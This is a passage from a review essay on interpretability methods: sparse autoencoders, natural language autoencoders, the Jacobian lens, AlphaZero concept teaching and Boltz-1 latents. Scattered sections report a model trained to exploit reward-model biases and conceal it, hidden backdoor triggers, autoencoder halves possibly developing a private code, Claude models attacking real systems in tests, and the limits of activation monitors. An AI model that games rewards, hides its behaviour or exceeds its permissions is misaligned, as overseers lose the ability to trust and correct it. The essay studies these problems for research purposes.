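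In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the reconstruction error of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Gao and colleagues had already found that this error seemed to level off above zero as dictionaries grew. Engels and colleagues tried to predict each error from the original activation with a linear map. The prediction would be perfect if the SAE's only fault were ignoring one direction, because the error would then be the activation's component along that direction. It would be less accurate if the SAE often activated the wrong latents, or if the activation wasn't a sum of directions.

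The linear map accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE and the layer. When the dictionary grew but the number of active latents stayed the same, the remaining, nonlinear part of the error stayed about the same size in the middle layers. Larger SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. A better procedure for choosing which latents to activate reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

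Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on the linear part and another on the nonlinear part to find out whether the two differ in kind. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained and the one for the nonlinear part 59%, and automated interpretation scores were about five points higher for the linear part. These differences are modest, but they fit the idea that the linear part contains more of the ordinary features that the first SAE had not yet learned.

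Restoring either part to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. Almost any change to an activation makes the predictions somewhat worse, so this doesn't show that the error contains concepts the model needs. Wes Gurnee had reported that SAE errors damaged predictions more than random changes of the same size. In follow-up work by others, the difference disappeared when the random changes pointed from one real activation towards another.

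These 2024 results apply to particular SAEs, so they don't show that a fixed share of a model's activity resists analysis. A concept may be missing from an SAE's dictionary because the concept was rare in the training text, the dictionary was too small, or the model doesn't represent the concept as a single direction.

### Circles and curves

The best-known features that a single direction can't represent are the days of the week and the months of the year. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues found that Mistral and Llama models arrange each of these sets in a circle. Pierucci and colleagues note that the models use these circles in modular arithmetic, such as working out which day comes four days after Thursday.

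If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle with Monday at 0°, Tuesday is at about 51° and Sunday at about −51°. A researcher who measured only along the direction that points to Monday would get the cosine of each angle, which is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, and couldn't tell them apart. Measuring along the perpendicular direction would separate them, because it gives the sines, 0.78 and −0.78. The model needs both coordinates, and can then add days by rotation, as the networks that learned modular addition do with numbers.

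A sparse autoencoder could represent the circle of days by learning one latent for each day. Raters would find all seven easy to describe, and the reconstruction might be nearly perfect. But the labels would leave out the order of the days, which the model's arithmetic depends on, so someone could understand every latent and still not know how the model did the calculation.

In 2025, Gurnee and others found that a language model represents the number of characters so far in a line of text as a position along a curve. A curve could let later parts of the network respond to a particular length, such as 40 characters, using a weighted sum of the coordinates. Along a straight line, any weighted sum rises or falls steadily, so it can't peak at 40. But if the model placed each count *n* at an angle of *n* degrees on part of a circle, the weighted sum *cos(n° − 40°)* would peak at 40 and be lower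 at 30 and 50.

Csordás and colleagues found "onion-like" features that don't lie in any linear subspace in small recurrent networks that store sequences. Researchers who looked only for straight directions would probably miss such structures or break them into confusing pieces. But a representation that isn't a straight direction can still stand for something familiar, such as the days of the week or a count of letters. Pierucci and colleagues therefore treat the shape of a representation and its intelligibility as separate questions.

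### Rebuilding activations from a description

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes in an activation where it would normally take in a word, and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to produce the original activation. The researchers train the two together to minimise

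*E‖h − R(V(h))‖²*,

where *h* is the activation, scaled to a length of 1, *V* is the verbalizer and *R* is the reconstructor.

This formula does not require the description to be readable, and in early experiments some verbalizers began producing garbled text while the reconstruction continued to improve. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which was instructed to imagine what a language model would find important in a passage. After this step alone, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that led to better reconstructions, with a penalty for departing too far from the initial style. After this second step, NLAs of three Claude models, each trained on a single layer, explained 60 to 80% of the variance.

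People may be able to understand less than 60 to 80% of what the model holds at that layer, because the reconstructor is itself a language model and can fill in much that the description leaves out. If the description mentions a Korean historical chronicle, the reconstructor can supply the tone, grammar and names that usually go with one, while a human reader may not think of any of these.

The verbalizer could get a perfect score without providing any insight. An activation depends only on the model's weights and the text it has processed so far, so the verbalizer could quote that text, and the reconstructor, which starts out as the early layers of the same model, could process it again and produce nearly the same activation. The quotation would identify the activation exactly, but the reader would not learn how the model had interpreted the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that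 the verbalizer did quote some of the text, although the length limit prevented it from quoting everything.

A longer description or a better verbalizer might put more of the missing 20 to 40% into words, and the score was still rising with additional training. In principle, an NLA can also pick up information that a model stores nonlinearly, which SAEs may miss.

### Whether a reader gets the same information

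The two halves of an NLA could develop a private code, in which the choice or order of words carries information that a person wouldn't notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, and the reduction in quality did not grow during training. If the NLA had used a code that depended on exact wording, the reduction should have been much larger.

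Shortening the description to a few sentences did more harm, as did rewriting it to remove contradictions. The researchers expected both changes to lose some information and did not count this as clear evidence of a code. It is still odd that contradictions should be useful. Several incompatible statements may together indicate roughly where an activation lies, just as several wrong guesses at a number can surround the right one.

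Some false claims in the descriptions also seem to help the reconstructor. For a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty, an NLA might claim that the text mentions a particular king when it doesn't. The wrong king's name seems to help by suggesting the right dynasty, but it misinforms a human reader. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, removing true ones damaged the reconstruction most, and removing false claims related to the text did more damage than removing unrelated false ones, though both trends were noisy. Translating a description into French would keep the king's name, so the tests for a private code could not detect this effect.

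*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. An NLA that began its training with implausible descriptions eventually explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an ordinary one, but almost all of its claims about the text were still implausible. The experiment used a small model, and descriptions of the larger Claude models are considerably more accurate, especially about general themes.

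Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstruction score tests whether a text picks out an activation, not whether it correctly describes what the activation does. For example, a description might connect an activation with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words alone are enough to find the right region of activation space, the claim about softening bad news does not improve the score by being true, and a false account of the activation's purpose could score equally well.

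An experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, illustrates the difference. His descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because the answers to ten yes-or-no questions are enough to distinguish 1,024 things. Chalnev took the result mostly as confirmation that the method was working rather than that the descriptions were good. Linear probes also classified the same activations more accurately than his system did, which suggests that the activations contained information the descriptions lost.

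A reconstructor trained separately from the verbalizer would be a better check than one trained with it, because a private convention would help only a reconstructor that had learned it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes between the scores from these two kinds of reconstructor. Even a separate reconstructor would test only how well the text identifies the activation, so claims about the model's reasoning need experiments on the model.

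Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran some experiments of this kind. In one, an NLA's description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with the word "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, changed related words to match, and calculated how the reconstructed activation changed. When they added this change to the model's own activation, its line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, the model had to give an odd number, although its instructions mentioned a reward for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced an activation change that made the model give odd numbers more often.

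The second result is more informative, since the edit didn't mention odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that it shows a causal link between the activation and the choice, but point out that the activation could represent a belief, the instructions themselves or a tendency towards certain outputs, because all of these would respond to the edit in the same way. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the topic of the description than for its psychological vocabulary.

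### Words that a model is ready to produce

Another way to find the verbal part of a model's activity is to ask which activations tend to make it produce particular words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with the Jacobian lens. A very small change to an activation in the middle of the network has an approximately proportional effect on the final layer, and a matrix called the Jacobian records that effect. The researchers averaged the matrix over 1,000 texts, and over the current position *t* and all later positions *t′*:

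*J = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(t)]*.

Multiplying an activation by *J* gives its typical effect on the final layer. The model's last step then converts this effect into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation makes the model more likely, on average, to produce now or later. Averaging removes effects specific to one text, so the lens finds words that the model could use if the occasion arose, even when it doesn't use them in the current text.

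In one example, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine" and later "seven", although the model wrote only the sentence. When the model had to count the characters in a line of 40, "forty" appeared, with 39 and 41 close by. So although a language model may store such a count on a curve, it can also have the count available as a word.

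The lens assigns each token a direction. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these directions could probably reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of points that can be reached by adding positive amounts of a few directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space then accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer. The limit of 25 is somewhat arbitrary, and a higher one would increase the share.

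The J-space holds a small share of a concept's activation but has a large effect on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to tell them about each of many concepts, recorded an activation for each, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Typically, only 6 to 7% of the variance in the result lay in the J-space. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another at every token position. They swapped either the part inside the J-space or the part outside, after scaling both to the same size. The new choice became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the part inside and 5% with the part outside. The 5% fell to zero when they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

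Over nine-tenths of what the model represents about a concept does almost nothing to help it name the concept, which is a good reason not to treat shares of variance as shares of importance.

Parts of the model's internal state outside the J-space still affect its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it to supply the word, it gave an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When they asked what part of speech came next, the label did appear. Tests with verb tense also showed the model using a grammatical property without its name appearing in the lens. Anthropic reports that, with the J-space blocked, Claude could still speak fluently, use correct grammar and recall simple facts, but lost more complex abilities. The J-space matters most when a model has to hold an intermediate result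 and reason with it.

Grammar, then, is one example of a computation that people have understood for centuries and that the model can carry out without verbalizing it. We therefore can't infer from the 10% figure that the other 90% is foreign to people. Pierucci and colleagues see the J-space as a concrete way to ask how much of a model's activity allows direct verbal access, a narrower question than how much of it people could understand.

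The figure probably also understates what the model can verbalize, because the basic lens can identify only concepts that fit into a single token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the approach to longer names by deriving a direction from the text of each candidate and comparing that direction with the activation. The lens is also unreliable in roughly the first third of the network, where its lists of words make little sense.

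NLAs can recover 60 to 80% of the variance through language, while the J-space contains at most 10% of it. The studies mostly used different models, but the figures differ mainly because they measure different things. An NLA description can mention grammar, genre and the last few letters of a text, and its reconstructor can infer whatever usually accompanies them. The J-space includes only the part of an activation that pushes the model towards producing particular words. A model's preference for the past tense might therefore contribute to the NLA figure but not to the J-space figure.

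### Three different findings

A concept can be missing from an SAE's dictionary and still be easy to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. An SAE trained on general text had latents for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting a reward model. That idea did appear in the output of an NLA trained on the same kind of text, at a layer just before the middle of the network. It did not appear in the output of NLAs trained on a later layer, so a failure to verbalize something may only mean that researchers looked at the wrong layer.

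Conversely, other methods can sometimes find what a model fails to verbalize. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to state the trigger even though researchers can detect it from the activations. The trigger could still be a short phrase that anyone would understand.

Successful reconstruction doesn't prove understanding either. Šekrst and Geld point out that an SAE would meet its training objective equally well if nobody could interpret its latents. A dictionary could therefore reconstruct every activation perfectly from units that people can't describe, and an NLA could do so from fluent sentences that are false.

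If part of a model's internal state isn't reconstructed, that is a finding about a particular dictionary or pair of networks. Whether the model verbalizes it depends on what the model expresses, or is ready to express, under certain conditions. Measurements of activations can't establish that people are unable to understand it, because such measurements don't involve anyone trying to learn the concept.

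## Teaching people what a model has learned in chess, biology and language

To find out whether people can learn a concept from a network, researchers have to try to teach it and then test the learners on new cases. If the learners improve, the concept may only have been unfamiliar. Few researchers have tried this, and the most complete attempt used chess. Chess suits this test because programs have long played better than any person, centuries of study have left a good record of what people know about the game, and a strong program can mark the learners' answers.

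### Extracting plans from AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. Human players already knew much of what it learned. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's activations, although the network was not trained on human games.

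The match with human concepts may weaken in the deeper layers of such networks. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, 2025) studied another strong chess network and detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50 to 65% in deeper ones. We would expect this if stronger play relied on less familiar concepts, but failing to find familiar concepts doesn't show what the deeper layers represent instead.

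In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first released as a preprint in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. The definition doesn't require people to understand the concept. They assume that each concept is a direction in activation space, and accept that they may miss concepts that aren't.

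They wanted concepts that explain a plan, not just a single position. They began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve something that AlphaZero had learned late in its training. For each one, the search procedure supplied a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and others that it considered worse. If *z⁺ₜ* and *z⁻ₜ* are the activations after *t* moves of the better and worse lines, the concept is the vector *v* that solves

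*minimise ‖v‖₁*, subject to *v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ* at every step *t*.

The quantity *‖v‖₁* is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*, and minimising it favours vectors that use few neurons. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so the better line has to score higher by some margin. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by preventing something.

Suppose there are three neurons and the margin is 1. At one step, the better line's activations differ from the worse line's by (1, 0, −3). The smallest vector that satisfies the condition is (0, 0, −⅓), so the plan seems to be about keeping the third neuron's activation low. A second worse line gives a difference of (1, 0, 1). The first vector fails for this line, and the smallest vector that works for both is (1, 0, 0), so the plan now seems to be about the first neuron. Schut and colleagues compared each preferred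 line with several worse ones because every comparison rules out some accidental solutions.

To decide which layers to search, the researchers counted how many independent directions the activations spanned for positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own. In layer 19, the count was 7,857 for the grandmasters' games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. In layer 23, the counts were 6,544 and 6,771. The researchers took this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human ones. The sign is weak because the count includes every direction in which the activations vary, even meaningless ones.

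### Choosing what to teach

Many of the vectors represented known ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two stages. The first stage tested teachability. For each vector, they collected other positions, which they called prototypes, that satisfied the same inequalities. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final version on some prototypes and tested it on the rest.

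These student networks learned as much about a concept from fifty passes through a small set of prototypes as they would have from 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. They also learned more from the prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

This stage removed 97.6% of the vectors. Schut and colleagues attribute the losses to the rule for choosing a student, which would presumably exclude any idea that even early versions of AlphaZero had learned. The figure therefore doesn't mean that 97.6% of what AlphaZero knows can't be taught.

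The second stage tested for novelty by comparing how well a vector could be rebuilt from directions typical of human games, *hᵢ*, and from directions typical of AlphaZero's games, *aᵢ*:

*novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²*.

The weights *βᵢ* and *γᵢ* are the values that minimize each error. Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if the score was positive for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original vectors after both stages.

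The novelty score is only a rough guide to what people know. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, which probably gave those games an advantage in the comparison. A plan may also be rare in human games because players understand it but avoid it. As Schut and colleagues point out, people play to beat an opponent who has limited time and energy, whereas AlphaZero learned to play the best move.

The teachability filter removed any concepts that even an earlier version of AlphaZero couldn't learn from examples, so the grandmasters never saw them. The study could therefore show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, but not that they can learn them all, and it was unlikely to find one that nobody could grasp.

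### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, were each taught three or four concepts, which differed between players. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept unaided. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles that used the same concepts. Puzzles were randomly assigned to come before or after the lesson. The players were not given a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

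| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The changes here are calculated from the counts. The paper gives the fourth player's improvement as 6 points, which would fit a count of 7 of 16, so one of its figures is probably a misprint. Together, the players solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. The first player accounted for 5 of the 11 extra solutions.

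Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. This standard error looks too small, because these results, a net gain of 11 puzzles, can't give one much below 0.3. The average gain would then be at most about 2.8 times its standard error rather than seven times, so the evidence for an improvement is weaker than the paper suggests.

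The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The second set of puzzles may have been easier by chance. The players may also have learned only that the answers tended to be surprising, and so looked harder for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely with top players, who routinely search for unobvious ideas.

Schut and colleagues compared each player only with his or her own earlier score. A comparison group of grandmasters who spent the same time on unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games could have helped to settle the matter. The researchers did make this comparison for the student networks, and found that training on one concept's prototypes also improved their play in random positions. The grandmasters might likewise have learned something about AlphaZero's general style. The paper describes the result as a proof of concept and calls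 for a larger study.

We can conclude very little from the five concepts without any improvement. Even a player who had learned to solve half of all puzzles of a certain kind would have a 31% chance of solving at most one out of four.

A concept that one grandmaster seems to have partly learned illustrates the lessons. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and only then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The detour weakens Black's king, although it seems to waste time. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade that players usually avoid. White is better after this trade if Black's pawn has moved, but lost if the pawn is still on its old square.

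The grandmaster called an idea from another puzzle for this concept "not natural". The same player solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues say the concept involves exploiting small weaknesses for long-term goals while improving the placement of the pieces. They concede that this description may be incomplete, and that it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common from AlphaZero's perspective. So a player may have begun to use the concept before anyone could state it properly. The individual ideas, such as provoking a weakness or sacrificing a queen, were already familiar, but AlphaZero combined them in a new way.

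### Checking latents against protein databases

In biology, protein databases provide another way to test whether a description of a latent holds beyond the examples that suggested it. A protein is a chain of amino acids, each called a residue. The databases record which residues bind metals, take part in chemical reactions or belong to a particular kind of fold. If a description implies that a latent is active at zinc-binding sites, researchers can check whether it is active at the sites recorded in the databases.

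*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* applies this check to Boltz-1, an open model that predicts the structure of proteins. For each of 35 known concepts in each of 21 layers, the study finds the best-matching latent and scores the match from 0 to 1, penalizing both missed sites and wrong activations. The best latents averaged 0.84 for types of amino acid, 0.67 for local folds and 0.21 for biological functions. The low score for functions doesn't show that Boltz-1 has concepts of function foreign to people, because the model might spread a familiar function over several latents, or the database might be incomplete.

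The study drew 150 rarely active latents from one middle layer and kept 141 after screening. It then ran the intruder test described earlier, with a language model as the judge. Only 17 latents (12%) passed. This may understate how many are understandable, because the judge relied heavily on the type of amino acid. A simple rule based only on amino acid type found 36.3% of the intruders, slightly more than the judge's 34.3%, and 16 of the 17 latents also passed when the rule replaced the judge.

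A language model also wrote a description of each latent that passed, and the study tested these descriptions as predictions. All 17 were right about the type of amino acid, and 11 of the 16 with a testable claim about the biological context were right about that too. The study tested the context claims by comparing only residues of the same type. For example, if 2% of all histidines (one of the amino acids) bind zinc, but 20% of the histidines that activate a latent do, the latent's selectivity for histidine can't explain the tenfold difference.

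One latent was active on the histidine in a short sequence found in enzymes called kinases. It was active on 9 of the 23 examples in the data, a 114-fold enrichment, and on no other residue in the proteins that contained the sequence. Four other latents were 6 to 13 times as likely to be active at zinc-binding sites as we would expect from the amino acids involved.

One of the four zinc latents had failed the intruder test, scoring 42% when the pass mark was 50%. It would have counted as uninterpretable on that test alone, even though biologists have a concept for what it detects.

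The zinc and kinase latents also failed to reappear reliably in SAEs trained with other random seeds. In Boltz-1, discarding latents that fail to reappear would have removed all five of these biologically specific ones, although in GPT-2 such latents mostly responded to superficial patterns. SAEs may recover rare but real patterns less consistently than common ones, but five latents are too few to show this.

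Everything the study confirmed was already known to biologists. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) defines an "unknown" as a concept that a researcher couldn't have named in advance as the answer to a question, though it may be well understood once found. The zinc latents fit this definition. Finding them is useful but doesn't extend what people can understand.

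Like Network Dissection, these checks can find only concepts that someone has already recorded, so a latent for a real but unnoticed property of proteins would fail them just as noise would. Biologists might distinguish the two by testing in the laboratory whether unannotated sites that activate the latent share a function. The Boltz-1 study acknowledges that some claims may need such experiments, and that a match with an annotation doesn't show that the model uses the latent in its predictions. The study had no human participants, so it tested the descriptions but not whether anyone learned from them.

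### New words for a model's concepts

The grandmasters could learn from examples alone because they had spent years learning from puzzles. In other fields, teachers may need a way to talk about the concept. In a 2025 position paper, *We can't understand AI using our existing vocabulary*, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed coining new words. People already coin words when they need them, such as "doomscrolling". *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "machine good" for a model's own notion of a good answer, which may differ from ours.

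*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on Gemma 3 4B, a small language model. The researchers added a new word to the model's vocabulary and initially gave it the embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word in the model) of an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single". They wrote prompts that ended by asking for the kind of answer the new word named, and paired them with answers that had a chosen property. They adjusted only the new word's embedding until the model tended to produce such answers.

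They did this for seven simple properties, including being short, flattering or wrong. On average, the new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. The lowest figure was 36%, for long answers.

The model could often define the new word, even though its training had included no definitions. When asked about the word for wrong answers, it described them as lacking complete, coherent or meaningful content. The model might have made up such a description, so Hewitt and colleagues replaced the new word in the prompt with the description and checked whether the model behaved the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. Long descriptions, which a stronger model compiled from the answers to 12 questions, closed 83% of the gap on average.

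Single words did less well. In an informal experiment, though, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to mean single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms, and one that it suggested was "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, the same request reduced the median length from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect a model in the same way, although people see no connection between them.

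It was the researchers themselves who judged that "lack" had little to do with brevity, and a reader might disagree, since a short answer lacks detail. Google developed both models, so they may have picked up the association from similar training. Some of the other synonyms seem to come from the word whose embedding the researchers started with:

| Property taught | Starting word | Synonyms the model gave | Largest share of the gap closed by any of them |
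|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | accurate | exact, precise, accurate, identical | 57% |
| Frequent use of "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated, single | 5% |
| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled, uncommon, unique | 25% |
| Wrong answers | single | small, tiny, little, mini | 24% |

"Solitary" and "lone" are ordinary synonyms for "single", and they barely made the model say "like" more often. "Exact" and "precise" are close to "accurate", and people also expect an exact answer to be short. These words may therefore reflect where the training started more than a private vocabulary. For other properties, such as long answers, the model gave sensible synonyms like "extensive" and "lengthy".

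Even a genuine machine-only synonym would not be a new concept to people. People already understand brevity, and the word "lack" is strange only because it makes a model answer briefly. Similarly, people already understand a preference for owls, and the lists of numbers are strange only because they made a model favor owls.

In another experiment, Hewitt and colleagues came closer to a machine's own concept. They taught Gemma a word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Nobody had described in words what such answers have in common. Gemma produced them 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% with only five examples in the prompt.

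Part of what Gemma learned may have been to keep answers short, because 63% of its answers to these requests were short. When the researchers also asked for many numbers, only 4% of the answers were short, and Gemma met Gemini's standard 24% of the time. It met the standard only 10% of the time when asked for many numbers without the word, so the word seems to convey something besides brevity. The experiment did not test whether a person could also learn the concept.

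### Predicting the concept on new cases

Kim and colleagues propose a test that would work for people. They treat a machine concept as a function *f* that assigns a value *c* to an input *x*, or to an input together with the model's output *y*:

*c = f(x, y)*.

The value might be whether the model would refuse a request, whether neuron 1383 is active, or whether a certain chess concept applies to a position. After a lesson, the learner predicts the value for new cases, and the experimenter compares these predictions with the model's values. This test measures how well the learner understands the concept by how accurate the predictions are.

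A learner can pass the test without putting the concept into words, so a grandmaster who recognises a pattern but can't define it could pass. The concept can be a single direction or a curve, and it can be new or already familiar.

In the chess study, players instead had to find AlphaZero's move and weren't asked whether a given concept applied. A player could find the move for some other reason, or recognise the concept and then miscalculate. Kim and colleagues suggest measuring task performance, such as a change in a player's Elo rating, when researchers can't determine the concept's true value. AlphaZero's activations do provide that value, so a future study could measure both task performance and whether players recognise the concept.

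High accuracy does not always show understanding. If a latent is active on 1% of texts, someone who always predicts that it will be inactive is right 99% of the time. Testing people on equal numbers of active and inactive cases would prevent them from scoring well this way. Shortcuts are harder to rule out. A person who believed that the "coff" latent stood for coffee would do well until the test included a coffin, just as the judge in the Boltz-1 study did well by looking only at amino acids. The new cases therefore need to include some where likely misunderstandings would lead to wrong answers.

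The test also needs a limit on time and tools. Otherwise, a person could do the network's arithmetic by hand and predict every activation correctly without learning anything about the concept.

A learner's failure is harder to interpret, because the teaching may have been poor. The grandmasters had a fixed amount of time and saw only AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies, so they can learn why their plans fail.

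Kim and colleagues propose going further by having a language model act as the tutor, an approach they call agentic interpretability. The model would keep track of what the learner knows, choose examples just beyond that, and set quizzes to find misunderstandings. Their paper reports no experiment, but it identifies several obstacles. Learners differ widely, which makes results hard to reproduce. A deceptive model could mislead its student. Even an honest model may be unable to explain its behavior, just as native speakers produce correct sentences without being able to explain the rules of grammar. A model might therefore teach a concept poorly even if people could learn it.

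## What can be done with a unit nobody can name

Researchers can measure a unit and intervene on it even if nobody has learned the concept behind it. Some uses of interpretability need nothing more. Others require a person to decide whether the unit's activity is relevant or harmful, which is hard without a description.

### Dangers nobody has named

Developers test language models for deception, power seeking, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and other dangers. Pierucci and colleagues point out that people chose every item on this list. Testers think of a danger, build a situation that might bring it out, and decide in advance what would count as finding it. They could therefore miss an internal distinction that affects a model's behavior but matches nothing on the list. Such a distinction might combine how closely someone is supervising the model, which tools it has and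 how near it is to finishing its task.

Pierucci and colleagues call this a problem of "construct completeness". They still consider tests for familiar dangers essential, but they also want researchers to search for internal variables that predict a model's actions, whether or not anyone can name them.

They also suggest how such variables might arise. When developers train several models together to cooperate, the models benefit from sending each other useful messages, even if people can't read them. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Kottur and colleagues in which agents communicated almost perfectly in codes that people found hard to interpret. In work by Lee and colleagues, agents that began with human language drifted away from it when training rewarded only success at the task. These experiments make unnamed distinctions more plausible but don't demonstrate any, because an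 unreadable code can still carry familiar content.

In 2026, Anthropic investigated tests in which Claude models had reached real computer systems, although their instructions described a simulation. One model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, yet making the truth clearer to it did not reliably stop its attacks. Anthropic then warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone. Pierucci and colleagues say the incident is evidence of how incomplete a readable explanation can be, not of a concept people lack.

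The argument covers two cases that call for different responses. In the first, the harm is familiar and only its internal cause is unnamed. If a model deletes a customer's files, testers can see the deletion whatever caused it, as long as they test a situation where it happens. An unnamed unit could help them find that situation, because they could search for inputs that strongly activate the unit and watch what the model does. In the second, nobody has thought of this kind of harm, so testers might see the behaviour and not recognise it as a problem.

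An unnamed unit is less useful in a monitor. Suppose an alarm goes off because unit 4,107 is unusually active. The unit might track attempted fraud or the vocabulary of Portuguese property law, so the operator doesn't know whether to intervene. The operator would have good reason to act if, in past records, the model had misbehaved in 30 of the 40 cases where the unit was highly active and in only 1 of 1,000 others. Doctors similarly predict diseases from substances in the blood before they know what the substances do. But somebody had to recognise the misbehaviour in those 31 cases, so the monitor still relies on a human judgement of harm. There would also be no records for a harm that has never occurred.

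### Uses that depend on a description

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method for removing unwanted influences from a classifier. In the paper's test, the classifier read short biographies and had to tell nurses from professors. Gender perfectly predicted profession in the training data, so the classifier could succeed there by detecting either. SHIFT finds the SAE latents that most affect the classifier's accuracy. A person then judges which of them are irrelevant to the task, and SHIFT ablates those.

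The training data can't replace the person here, because a latent for gender and a latent for profession would predict the answer equally well. Only someone who knows what the latents respond to can tell which to remove. If nobody could describe a latent, the person would have to guess whether to remove it. Keeping it might preserve the bias, and removing it might discard a real sign of the profession.

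A critical post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that this task is too simple to validate the method. Words such as "she" reveal gender directly, so an SAE whose latents responded only to particular words would have been enough to succeed. The post concludes only that this test can't show how well SHIFT works, not that the method is bad. Descriptions are most reliable for simple latents like these, so a harder test would also depend more on the judge's labels.

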